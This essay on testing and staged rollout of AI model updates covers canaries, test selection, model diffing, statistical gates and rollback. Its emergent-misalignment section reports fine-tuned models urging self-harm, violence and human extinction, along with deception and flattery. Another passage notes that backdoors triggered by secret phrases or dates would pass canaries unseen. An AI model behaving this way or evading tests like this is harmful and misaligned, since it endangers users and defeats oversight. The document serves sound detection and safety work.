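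More realistic tests can come closer to ordinary use, and OpenAI's replayed coding sessions were hard for another model to distinguish from real ones. A canary is more realistic still because its requests come from users. If a model behaves badly whenever it believes it is in ordinary use, a developer with good monitoring could see this within the first hour rather than after a week. But a model whose bad behaviour is triggered by a secret phrase or a later date would behave as well in the canary as in the tests.

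## How widely a change should be tested

Developers cannot run every test on every edited label or reworded prompt, and someone has to investigate each result that seems bad. They usually compromise with a proportional rule, testing a change more broadly the further it reaches. Breadth means the range of tasks and conditions the tests cover, not the number of cases. For example, a developer could replay a million conversations about cooking without learning whether an update had made the model worse at arithmetic.

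The rule only works if the developer can tell what a change might affect before testing it. In ordinary software, engineers often can.

### Test selection at Facebook

The pieces of code in a program call one another, and software tools track these links. If an engineer edits a function that calculates sales tax, the tools can list every piece of code that uses it, directly or indirectly, and every test that runs any of that code. Tests not on the list should give the same results as before, so the engineer can skip them.

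At Facebook, even the shortened list was too long to run for every change. In 2018 the company described predictive test selection, a system that uses past changes and their test results to predict which tests on the list a new change will break. Facebook reported that, over more than a year of use, the system ran about a third of the tests on the list and caught more than 99.9% of faulty changes before other engineers saw them. It also halved computing costs.

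The system caught a little over 95% of individual test failures, a smaller share than it caught of bad changes. This makes sense because a bad change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to expose it. If a change breaks three tests and the system has an independent 5% chance of skipping each, it will skip all three once in 8,000 times.

*Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that how often a test has failed is a good guide to whether it is worth running, but cannot identify a test that is about to fail for the first time. A list of code links also leaves out faults triggered by unusual data, such as the blank fields that crashed Google Cloud.

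### Emergent misalignment

A developer cannot look up which behaviours an edit to a language model will leave unchanged, because the same weights help to produce answers on many subjects and the model processes its system prompt before every request.

The best-known demonstration came in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers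 call the effect emergent misalignment.

Betley's team also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for a security class. That model did not become hostile in general. A developer who inspected only the code could not have told the two cases apart.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and got a stronger one by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. One model, trained only on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money fast. When the team mixed good and bad examples, 75% of the code examples had to be bad before the model became mildly misaligned, but 25% was enough with health advice. Training a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers,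 even to questions unrelated to code.

Few developers would knowingly train a model on data this bad. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary text written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Narrow training therefore probably doesn't usually cause emergent misalignment, but because it can, a developer cannot assume that its effects will be narrow.

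The size of the effect also varies enormously between models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 data sets chosen to cause it, and asked 3,202 questions about eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out questions on the subject of the training data, and measured each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become:

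shift = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

A model that deceived people in 50% of cases before training and 71% afterwards would have a shift of 0.42. The average shift ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen's near-zero figure may be due to the training method, which left large parts of its unusual design untouched. The team trained each combination only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

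The eight general questions usually asked are not enough to check for all this. On average, the models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions, but they shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

The size of an edit is a poor measure of how widely it affects a model's behavior. Thirteen separate training runs left Qwen3.8-27B almost unchanged, while one instruction about brevity in Claude Code's prompt lowered an evaluation score by 3%.

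### Negative flips

An average can also hide a regression on the very tasks that the developer did test. When a new version fails a case that the old one passed, researchers call it a negative flip. Suppose a developer gives both versions the same 10,000 cases:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 7,800 | 200 | 8,000 |
| Old version failed | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
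| Total | 8,100 | 1,900 | 10,000 |

The score rises from 80% to 81%, so a gate based only on the average would promote the update. But the new version fails 200 cases that the old one passed, a regression rate of 2%. If most of the 200 come from one customer's billing system, the higher average will not make up for that customer's failures.

*Test Before You Deploy* cites an example that the average would have hidden in a different way. Between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% on one set of problems. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code. A person could ignore these marks, but a program that ran the answers directly would have stopped working.

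Counting flips requires testing both versions on the same cases, which also makes the average more precise. In the table, the uncertainty in the one-point gain comes only from the 500 cases whose result changed, and the 95% margin of error is about 0.44 points. If the developer had tested each version on a separate sample of 10,000 cases, the margin would have been about 1.1 points, and the gain could have been due to chance.

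Some flips will occur even if nothing has changed, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are ones the old version passes 90% of the time. Two runs of the old version would then differ on about 180 of them, with 90 apparently broken and 90 apparently fixed. A developer should therefore first run the old version twice and compare the results. In this example, that would account for about 90 of the 200 broken cases, leaving about 110 to explain.

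### Measuring reach before choosing the tests

The same paired comparison can help a developer find out what a change affects. In *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Anthropic argues that benchmarks written by people can test only for risks that somebody has already thought of. Its alternative is model diffing, which looks for differences between models the way a programmer's "diff" tool shows which lines differ between two versions of a file.

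The simplest method uses only the answers. The developer gives both versions a broad sample of prompts and uses another language model to describe how each pair of answers differs. In the procedure from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the describing model summarises the differences for 100 prompts at a time, then turns recurring differences into statements such as "the new version is more apologetic", worded so that a grader could look for the property in a single answer. The developer can add these statements to the test plan.

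More elaborate methods may not do much better. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared an improved version of this approach with one that uses the model's internal features. The two performed about equally well, and the differences in behaviour that the simpler one found were typically more general. This helps companies that build on someone else's model, since they can see its answers but not its internals.

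A developer can remove one line of a system prompt at a time and rerun the tests, as Anthropic did while investigating Claude Code. A 40-line prompt needs 41 runs, including one with the whole prompt, which comes to 205,000 answers with 5,000 varied questions. A developer adding a single line needs only two runs, one with it and one without. Removing lines one at a time can miss overlaps. If two lines both ask for short answers, removing either one may change nothing. Testing all 780 pairs would take another 3.9 million answers, so it makes sense to test only the pairs that deal with similar things.

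New weights need a broader search, and here a developer can use information that never appears in the answers, such as the scores a model gives to every possible next token. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, have both versions read ordinary web text and calculate, at each point:

difference = new version's score for a token − old version's score

They then count which tokens most often have the largest score increases. A model trained on articles about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. In a model with dozens of planted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of them without using any questions aimed at the biases. Both versions must use the same vocabulary, as they usually do in an update.

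Another method compares the models' internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measures activity at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts, and averages the difference between the new version and the old one. Researchers can translate this average into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the texts had nothing to do with finance. Compared with an AI investigator that could only chat with the models, one that also had this information was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general purpose and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

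These traces are clearest when the training data all share one subject, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them. Kocher and colleagues found that their own method was less affected, even with two parts of unrelated text to one part of training data. The training data for a commercial update cover far more subjects than these mixtures did.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that internal comparisons can give an early warning. They broke GPT-4o's activity down into 2.1 million features, each ideally corresponding to one concept, and looked for those that had become more active in the misaligned models. One was a "toxic persona" feature that normally responds to quotations from unsavoury characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour. The feature became noticeably more active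 with only 5% bad training data, a level at which behavioural tests still showed 0% misalignment.

A developer could add this feature to a release test, but the team found it by studying models they already knew were misaligned. They also acknowledge that their short, narrow training runs made the change easy to find. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes heavier methods that train a separate network on the differences between two models. It is hard to say which method works best because, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), three recent methods have no common way of scoring results, so their published figures can't be compared.

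Developers may even be able to estimate before training how far a change's effects will reach. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question, recorded before narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This could help developers pick the questions most worth testing.

For now, a developer should use these comparisons to add tests, not remove them. A clear trace of an unexpected subject is a good reason to test it, but the lack of a trace may only mean that the training data were varied.

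### The cost of testing widely

Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a developer runs 100 independent tests on a harmless update, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a regression, about five will show one. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so a rule that blocks an update after any alarm would block nearly every harmless update.

A developer running 100 tests can keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5% by dividing that 5% by the number of tests, so that each has only a 0.05% chance of a false alarm. Each test then needs about 2.8 times as many cases as it would with a 5% chance of a false alarm to have the same 80% chance of detecting a real regression.

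The developer can run fewer test cases by keeping the 5% level and repeating only the tests that raised an alarm, using fresh cases. On average, 0.25 of the five false alarms would recur. But a real regression also has to show up twice. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance of detecting it both times is 64%. Making the second test large enough to detect it 95% of the time raises the overall chance to 76%. Since the developer has to repeat only a handful of tests, it can usually make them large.

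The cases must be new because whatever accident in the first set caused the false alarm could cause it again if that set were rerun.

A gate requires more test cases if the developer must rule out a loss on every measure, as in Lonkar's Evidence-Governed Evolution. His planning example has three tests and needs about 254,000 cases in total for the first candidate. By the same formula, 100 tests would need about 14 million, although the developer could reduce this by scoring some cases on several measures. Lonkar notes that one overall score can hide a regression for a particular group of users, but a separate score for each group multiplies the number of tests. He suggests arranging the measures in a hierarchy and fixing the order of testing beforehand, but has not worked out how to do it.

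An average score can also hide rare catastrophic errors. If an update causes one such error in 10,000 cases, the average on a 0-to-1 scale may fall by just 0.0001. Lonkar recommends setting a separate limit for these errors.

### Three ways of sorting changes

Because full testing is so expensive, several authors propose sorting changes into tiers. Lonkar gives examples for three tiers. A low-impact change might alter wording without affecting the agent's permissions. A medium-impact change might affect how the agent retrieves memories or assigns tasks. A high-impact change might give the agent access to sensitive data, or alter financial processes or safety controls. Higher tiers can require more protected abilities, tighter tolerances and a person's approval.

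*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) covers software for fields such as clinical research and sets tiers of testing according to what the developer changes. Switching to another company's model, or giving the product a new purpose, would trigger the full set of regression tests and attempts by testers to break the system. A minor prompt change might need only part of the set, plus monitoring. Nobody has yet evaluated this framework across several organisations.

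Both schemes would probably have put Claude Code's brevity instruction in the lowest tier, since it changed only the wording of a prompt. Their tiers are a sensible guide to how much harm a faulty change could do, because an agent that can move money is more dangerous than one that cannot, but they are less reliable for predicting how many behaviours a change will affect.

*Test Before You Deploy* avoids the problem by sorting the uses of a model instead of the changes to it. This suits customers of a hosted model, who may not know what has changed. In its example, a company that uses a model to write code sets a separate threshold for each kind of work. At least 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all the structured data must be in the right format, and none of the code may contain a security violation. Every update must meet all three thresholds, so good database code cannot make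 up for badly formatted data.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li tried the idea on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Code for databases and for logging in users stayed stable from model to model, but the results varied on tasks that called for JSON, a strict format for exchanging data. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and others added explanations after being told to supply only code. An overall score might have hidden these differences between tasks.

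The trial was small, and the team calls it exploratory. Five runs are also too few to check a threshold of 100%. A model that gets the format right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of doing so five times in a row. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The team suspects that Anthropic changed something on its servers, but with so few runs, chance could equally explain the failure.

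### Official rules on changed models

Regulators face the same choice between retesting everything and trusting that a change is small. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full risk assessment. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on tests of dangerous abilities, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. A qualifying model does not need independent outside evaluators, for example.

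The Code also requires developers to update their safety reports when something seriously undermines the case for a model's safety, such as further training that gives it new abilities. Companies must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. An advantage of this approach is that it judges a change by its measured effects. But a short set of tests for dangerous abilities could miss a change in behaviour like emergent misalignment, which does not make a model more capable.

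Under December 2024 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the risks involved. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. This works well for a device with one job, such as finding tumours in scans, because the company can list what might go wrong. A general chatbot has too many uses for such a list to be complete.

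Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 based testing on the size of the change. It called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown at least fourfold in risky areas, or when six months' worth of improvements from further training and similar techniques had accumulated. More computing power generally makes models more capable, so the fourfold threshold was a reasonable trigger for testing dangerous abilities. Training on Betley's 6,000 examples would have fallen far below that threshold. The six-month condition was useful because many small updates can add up to a large one.

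### Three updates assigned to tiers

Suppose the developer of a chat model is planning three updates. The first adds an instruction to the system prompt to use British spelling. The second installs a new compiler for two types of chip. The third replaces the weights with a version trained on better medical answers.

Measuring reach first seems to conflict with Lonkar's rule that the developer must settle the tier before testing. The developer can avoid the conflict by fixing a starting tier for each kind of change and letting the measurement raise that tier but not lower it. The final tests should also use different cases from those used to measure reach.

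| Update | Starting tier | First measurement | Tests before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt line | Focused | 10,000 varied prompts with and without the line | Spelling, a short general set, and anything the comparison shows has changed |
| New compiler | Focused on operating conditions | The same inputs on the old and new compilers | Every combination of chip, batch size and input length in use |
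| New weights | Full | Paired answers, token scores and internal activity | All protected abilities, safety tests and audits, including subjects unrelated to medicine |

The prompt line looks trivial, but the comparison might show that the model has begun to write "colour" in web page code, where browsers recognise only "color". The developer would then move the change up a tier and add the coding tests, which it would have had no reason to do from reading the line.

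The compiler should leave the answers essentially unchanged on every subject, so the developer can use fairly few prompts and vary the conditions instead. A test with 1,000 prompts, five batch sizes, three input lengths and two types of chip would need 30,000 runs on each compiler. The developer can compare the model's token probabilities instead of having people judge the quality of the answers. A test like this would have had a good chance of finding the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025.

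The new weights start in the top tier even though their purpose is narrow, because enough bad advice in the medical data could also damage answers about money or politics. With 100 measures, the developer should expect about five false alarms and set aside fresh cases to check them.

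## Using both: joint rules, the cost of delay and the limits of rollback

The developer of the new medical weights must still decide how long to run them as a canary. On the large service, where the canary receives 1% of traffic, a developer who required 30,000 clean conversations would promote the update after about seven hours. On the small service, a developer who waited seven days would promote it after 70 conversations. A joint rule prevents both outcomes by requiring a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of days. It also allows the developer to stop at any point if the update causes harm.

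### A minimum of each and a stop for harm

A joint rule helps catch both slow faults, which take time to appear however many conversations are run, and rare faults, which a quiet service may not expose even after extra days.

Suppose the rule requires seven days and 30,000 clean conversations, enough to rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000. The large service reaches the count on the first day, then waits for the seven days to pass. A service with 20,000 conversations a day and a 5% canary would take 30 days to reach the count. If its first two days were clean, it could raise the canary to 25% and finish in a total of less than eight days.

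The stopping rule needs no minimum, because one leaked password in the first hour is enough reason to halt a canary. Excellent results in that hour don't justify skipping the rest of the week. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends deciding in advance what will stop the canary and who has the authority to stop it. The tier of the change determines how long the canary lasts and how much it may do. Splitting live traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, but Lonkar suggests shadow traffic or a person's approval of each action for one that edits records.

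*From 5% Canary to 50% A/B to 100% Rollout*, published by FeatBit, which sells software for switching features on and off, gives a sample gate of this kind. The new version starts as a "canary", receiving 5% of traffic for at least 24 hours. It advances only if it has caused no critical incidents and its speed, error rate, cost and quality are acceptable. Missing measurements block promotion, because "a silent canary is not evidence". The developer then compares the two versions on equal shares of traffic to see whether the new one is better. However, the gate sets no minimum number of requests for the canary. On a service with 1,000 conversations a day, the new version could advance after handling only 50, when its failure rate might still be as high as 6%.

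### How the FDA combined time and evidence for COVID-19 vaccines

In October 2020 the FDA set conditions for the emergency use of COVID-19 vaccines. Companies had to follow at least half of trial participants for two months or more after their last dose. They also needed at least five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group, according to GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020), and well over 3,000 vaccine recipients, according to TechTarget's *FDA Issues Guidance for Emergency Use of COVID-19 Vaccines*.

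The trials counted infections to find out whether a vaccine worked. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech planned their final analysis for when 164 participants had caught COVID-19, however long that took. They counted 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. With twice as many volunteers, the trial would have reached its target in about half the time.

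Extra volunteers could not speed up the safety check in the same way, because some reactions take weeks to develop. FDA officials Krause and Gruber (2020) explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that harms plausibly linked to vaccination generally start within six weeks. Two months left some time to notice and assess them. Similarly, the *Preliminary Report of Nationwide COVID-19 Vaccine Compensation in Taiwan* found that only 2.1% of the problems reported in compensation claims began more than six weeks after vaccination. But the claims may understate slow reactions, because people are less likely to blame a vaccine for an illness that starts months later.

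On 9 November Pfizer (2020) announced that its vaccine was more than 90% effective, based on the first 94 cases. The company still had to wait for the two-month safety data, which it had by 18 November. It applied for authorisation two days later.

Neither minimum was large enough to find the rarest harms. AstraZeneca's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine recorded no cases of a dangerous syndrome that combines blood clots with a low platelet count. With 21,634 people in the vaccine group, the rate could still have been as high as 1 in 7,200. A later analysis, *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine*, still found no cases after median follow-up had grown from 92 days to 236. Doctors recognised the syndrome in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine. If a harm affects one recipient in 100,000, a trial of that size has an 81% chance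 of missing it, even if every case appears within a fortnight.

The FDA had expected to miss some harms. Its vaccines chief, Peter Marks, called the two-month median "not perfect" and said monitoring would continue after authorisation (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*). In the first month of vaccination, US health agencies collected reports that people sent in and also ran an active monitoring system (Gee, Marquez and colleagues, 2021, *First Month of COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Monitoring*).

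AI developers could count the waiting period from when each user receives the update, as the FDA counted from each participant's last dose. A soak period usually starts when the rollout begins, so a user who joins the canary on day six has had the update for only one day when a seven-day soak ends. For an assistant that stores notes about people or may affect their mood, a developer could require at least half of the canary's users to have had the update for a set time before promoting it.

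Choosing that time is much harder for AI. Krause and Gruber justified two months partly by long experience of when vaccine reactions appear, and no comparable record exists for faults in language models. But developers can often restore an earlier model, whereas nobody can withdraw a vaccine from a person who has received it, and this is a reason to accept a shorter wait.

### When to stop waiting

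A developer can estimate how long to wait by comparing the likely benefit of another day with its cost. Let π be the chance that the update has a serious fault, and λ the daily rate at which observation would reveal the fault if it exists. For small values, λ is close to the chance of finding it on a given day. L is the loss if the developer promotes a faulty update, and c is the cost of each day's delay. After t days without finding the fault, the updated chance that it exists is:

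πe^(−λt) ÷ [πe^(−λt) + 1 − π]

The developer should keep waiting as long as:

updated chance × λ × L > c

The left side is roughly the loss that another day of observation would prevent. Suppose π is 5%, λ is 0.2, L is $100,000 and c is $500. At first, a day of waiting saves about 0.05 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $1,000, twice what it costs. Each clean day makes the fault less likely. After about 3.6 days, its probability falls to 2.5% and another day would save only $500, which is no more than it costs, so the developer should promote the update.

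On these figures, promoting the update immediately has an expected cost of 5. Waiting lowers the total, including the cost of delay, until day 3.6, when it is about 4.2. The total is about 4.7 for a seven-day soak and about 7.1 for a 14-day soak, so a 14-day soak is worse than not waiting.

The table keeps c at 0.5 and changes the other figures.

| Situation | π | λ | L | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
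| Original example | 5% | 0.2 | 100 | 3.6 days |
| Riskier update | 10% | 0.2 | 100 | 7.3 days |
| Earlier tests have halved the risk | 2.5% | 0.2 | 100 | None |
| Better monitoring | 5% | 1 | 100 | 2.3 days |
| Poor monitoring | 5% | 0.02 | 100 | None |
| Poor monitoring, more serious fault | 5% | 0.02 | 1,000 | 36 days |

When monitoring is poor, waiting is often not worthwhile, because each day adds little chance of finding the fault. But if the possible loss is ten times larger, even that small chance justifies waiting, and the best wait becomes about 36 days. Better monitoring would help more in either case.

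The calculation assumes that there is at most one serious fault, that the canary does little harm, and that there are no false alarms. It also assumes that once the developer finds the fault, it keeps the old version at no further loss. The inputs are rough estimates. A developer can base π on how often it has had to withdraw similar updates, and λ on how quickly it found their faults. This estimate of λ is probably too high, because the record leaves out faults that nobody found.

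The most important assumption is that λ stays the same from day to day. Suppose instead that a fault, if there is one, always appears on day ten. On the first day λ is zero, so a developer following the rule would promote the update immediately. But if L is 1,000 and π is 5%, waiting ten days costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of 50. A fixed minimum is useful when the developer has reason to expect a delay like this, as the FDA had with vaccine reactions. After that minimum, the developer can use the day-by-day calculation to decide whether to wait longer.

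### The cost of delay

While an update waits, most users go without its improvements and remain exposed to any fault it repairs. Suppose the current model gives 100 harmful answers a day and a repair would prevent 90 of them. A seven-day canary at 1% of traffic would allow about 620 harmful answers that an immediate release would have prevented. Sometimes the developer can restore an older version while testing the repair. The older version already has a record in live use, so it doesn't need a new soak.

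Competition makes delay more harmful. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that AI models had a half-life of six weeks, according to data from Vercel, and that most traffic went to models less than two months old. Vercel runs a gateway through which software companies send requests to many developers' models.

If a model's value halves every six weeks from the day it is ready, a seven-day delay loses 11% of its lifetime value, a four-week delay 37%, and an eight-week delay 60%. These figures are probably too high for most developers. Vercel's customers can switch models easily, and its *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads use more than 30 different models on average. A hospital that has to check each new model would switch more slowly. Some of the traffic also moves to the same developer's next model, so the developer keeps it.

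A half-life of six weeks causes a different problem for Pan's soak of four to eight weeks after full release, because half of the users may have moved to another model before the soak ends. A slow fault would then have fewer conversations to appear in, and the developer might be looking for it in a model that was about to be replaced.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

A quick rollback reduces L, and so the time worth waiting. The loss has three main parts:

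L = daily harm × (days to notice + days to reverse) + permanent harm

In the original example, L could be 100 because a fault costs 25 a day, and the developer takes three days to notice it and one to reverse it. If the developer noticed it in one day, L would be 50. The first day of waiting would then save no more than it cost, so the developer could promote the update immediately and watch it closely. But if, with the original four-day delay, the fault also led an agent to make 900 in unrecoverable payments, L would be 1,000 and the best wait would be about 15 days.

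Permanent harm matters more as agents do more of the work. OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to many models, found that agents sent 79% of its tokens by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025 (*State of AI 2026*, 2026). An agent may have emailed customers or deleted files before anyone notices a fault, and restoring the old model does not undo either action. Lonkar recommends identifying such actions before the canary starts and controlling them more strictly. The developer should also rehearse the rollback. If the update has rewritten an agent's stored memory, for instance, the old version may not work properly without an earlier copy of that memory.

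Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026. A developer could run a new model on its own servers for a few weeks before publishing the weights, while a rollback is still possible. Like any soak, this would miss a backdoor if nobody typed its trigger during those weeks.

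Restoring an old model also doesn't remove faults that the withdrawn model may have passed to its successor through training data or code it wrote. This is one reason for proposals to wait before using new models to help build their successors.

Users may also have adapted to an update before it is rolled back. tianpan.co's *The User Adaptation Trap* describes people who respond to a flattering model by adding "be critical" to their requests. After a rollback, the same words can make a balanced model too harsh, which leads to new complaints. Pan gives no figures for how often this happens. If habits form this way, developers have another reason to find behavioural faults while few people have the update. Pan suggests counting phrases such as "that's not what I meant", which may become more frequent before formal complaints do.

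A company that builds on someone else's model may have no old version to restore. *The Model Release Treadmill*, by the consultancy SoftwareSeni, warns that requests to a retired model either fail or go to a different, possibly weaker one. Changing the model's name in a settings file takes an afternoon, but checking every prompt against the replacement takes weeks, so the company should start those checks well before the retirement date.

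### Objections to joint rules

Critics can fairly object that a joint rule adds delay without proof that it prevents harm. Nobody has published a comparison of similar AI updates put through a joint rule, a timer alone and an evidence gate alone. The vaccine example is not proof either. Pfizer's two-month safety data revealed no serious concerns, so the extra wait did not change the decision about that vaccine, though it did provide evidence that serious reactions were not common. Krause and Gruber also argued that cutting the wait short could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorisation, but a private company changing its chatbot has less need of that kind of public trust.

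A developer can use its own records to check whether the extra days are worthwhile. Suppose its canaries reach the required count in one day but must run for seven, and the other six days have revealed no faults in 100 updates. By the rule of three, those six days have at most about a 3% chance of revealing a fault in the next similar update. If L is 100, they would prevent an expected loss of at most 3. The cost of delay, at 0.5 a day, would also be 3, so the developer could reasonably drop the six days for that type of change. It would have to keep looking for faults after promotion, in case the six days had missed some.

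Another objection is that people treat minimums as targets. The most popular dependency cooldown, seven days, is also the shortest that one well-known checker accepts by default. An AI developer could satisfy a joint rule by using easy requests to reach the required count and letting the waiting period pass without anyone checking the answers.

Promoting an update as soon as it meets the minimum is fine if the minimum is high enough. Pfizer applied for authorisation within days of meeting the FDA's condition, and the trial continued to collect data. The FDA kept a higher standard for full approval, which generally required at least six months of safety follow-up. A developer could likewise release an update to a quarter of users once it meets the minimum, and require more evidence before releasing it to everyone or letting it act without a person's approval.

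The developer can make the count harder to pad by setting separate minimums for different uses, such as 5,000 coding sessions and 5,000 conversations with stored notes. It also needs to decide beforehand whether unclear results justify extending the canary. Lonkar's scheme allows further sampling only if the developer planned for it or uses a sequential test.
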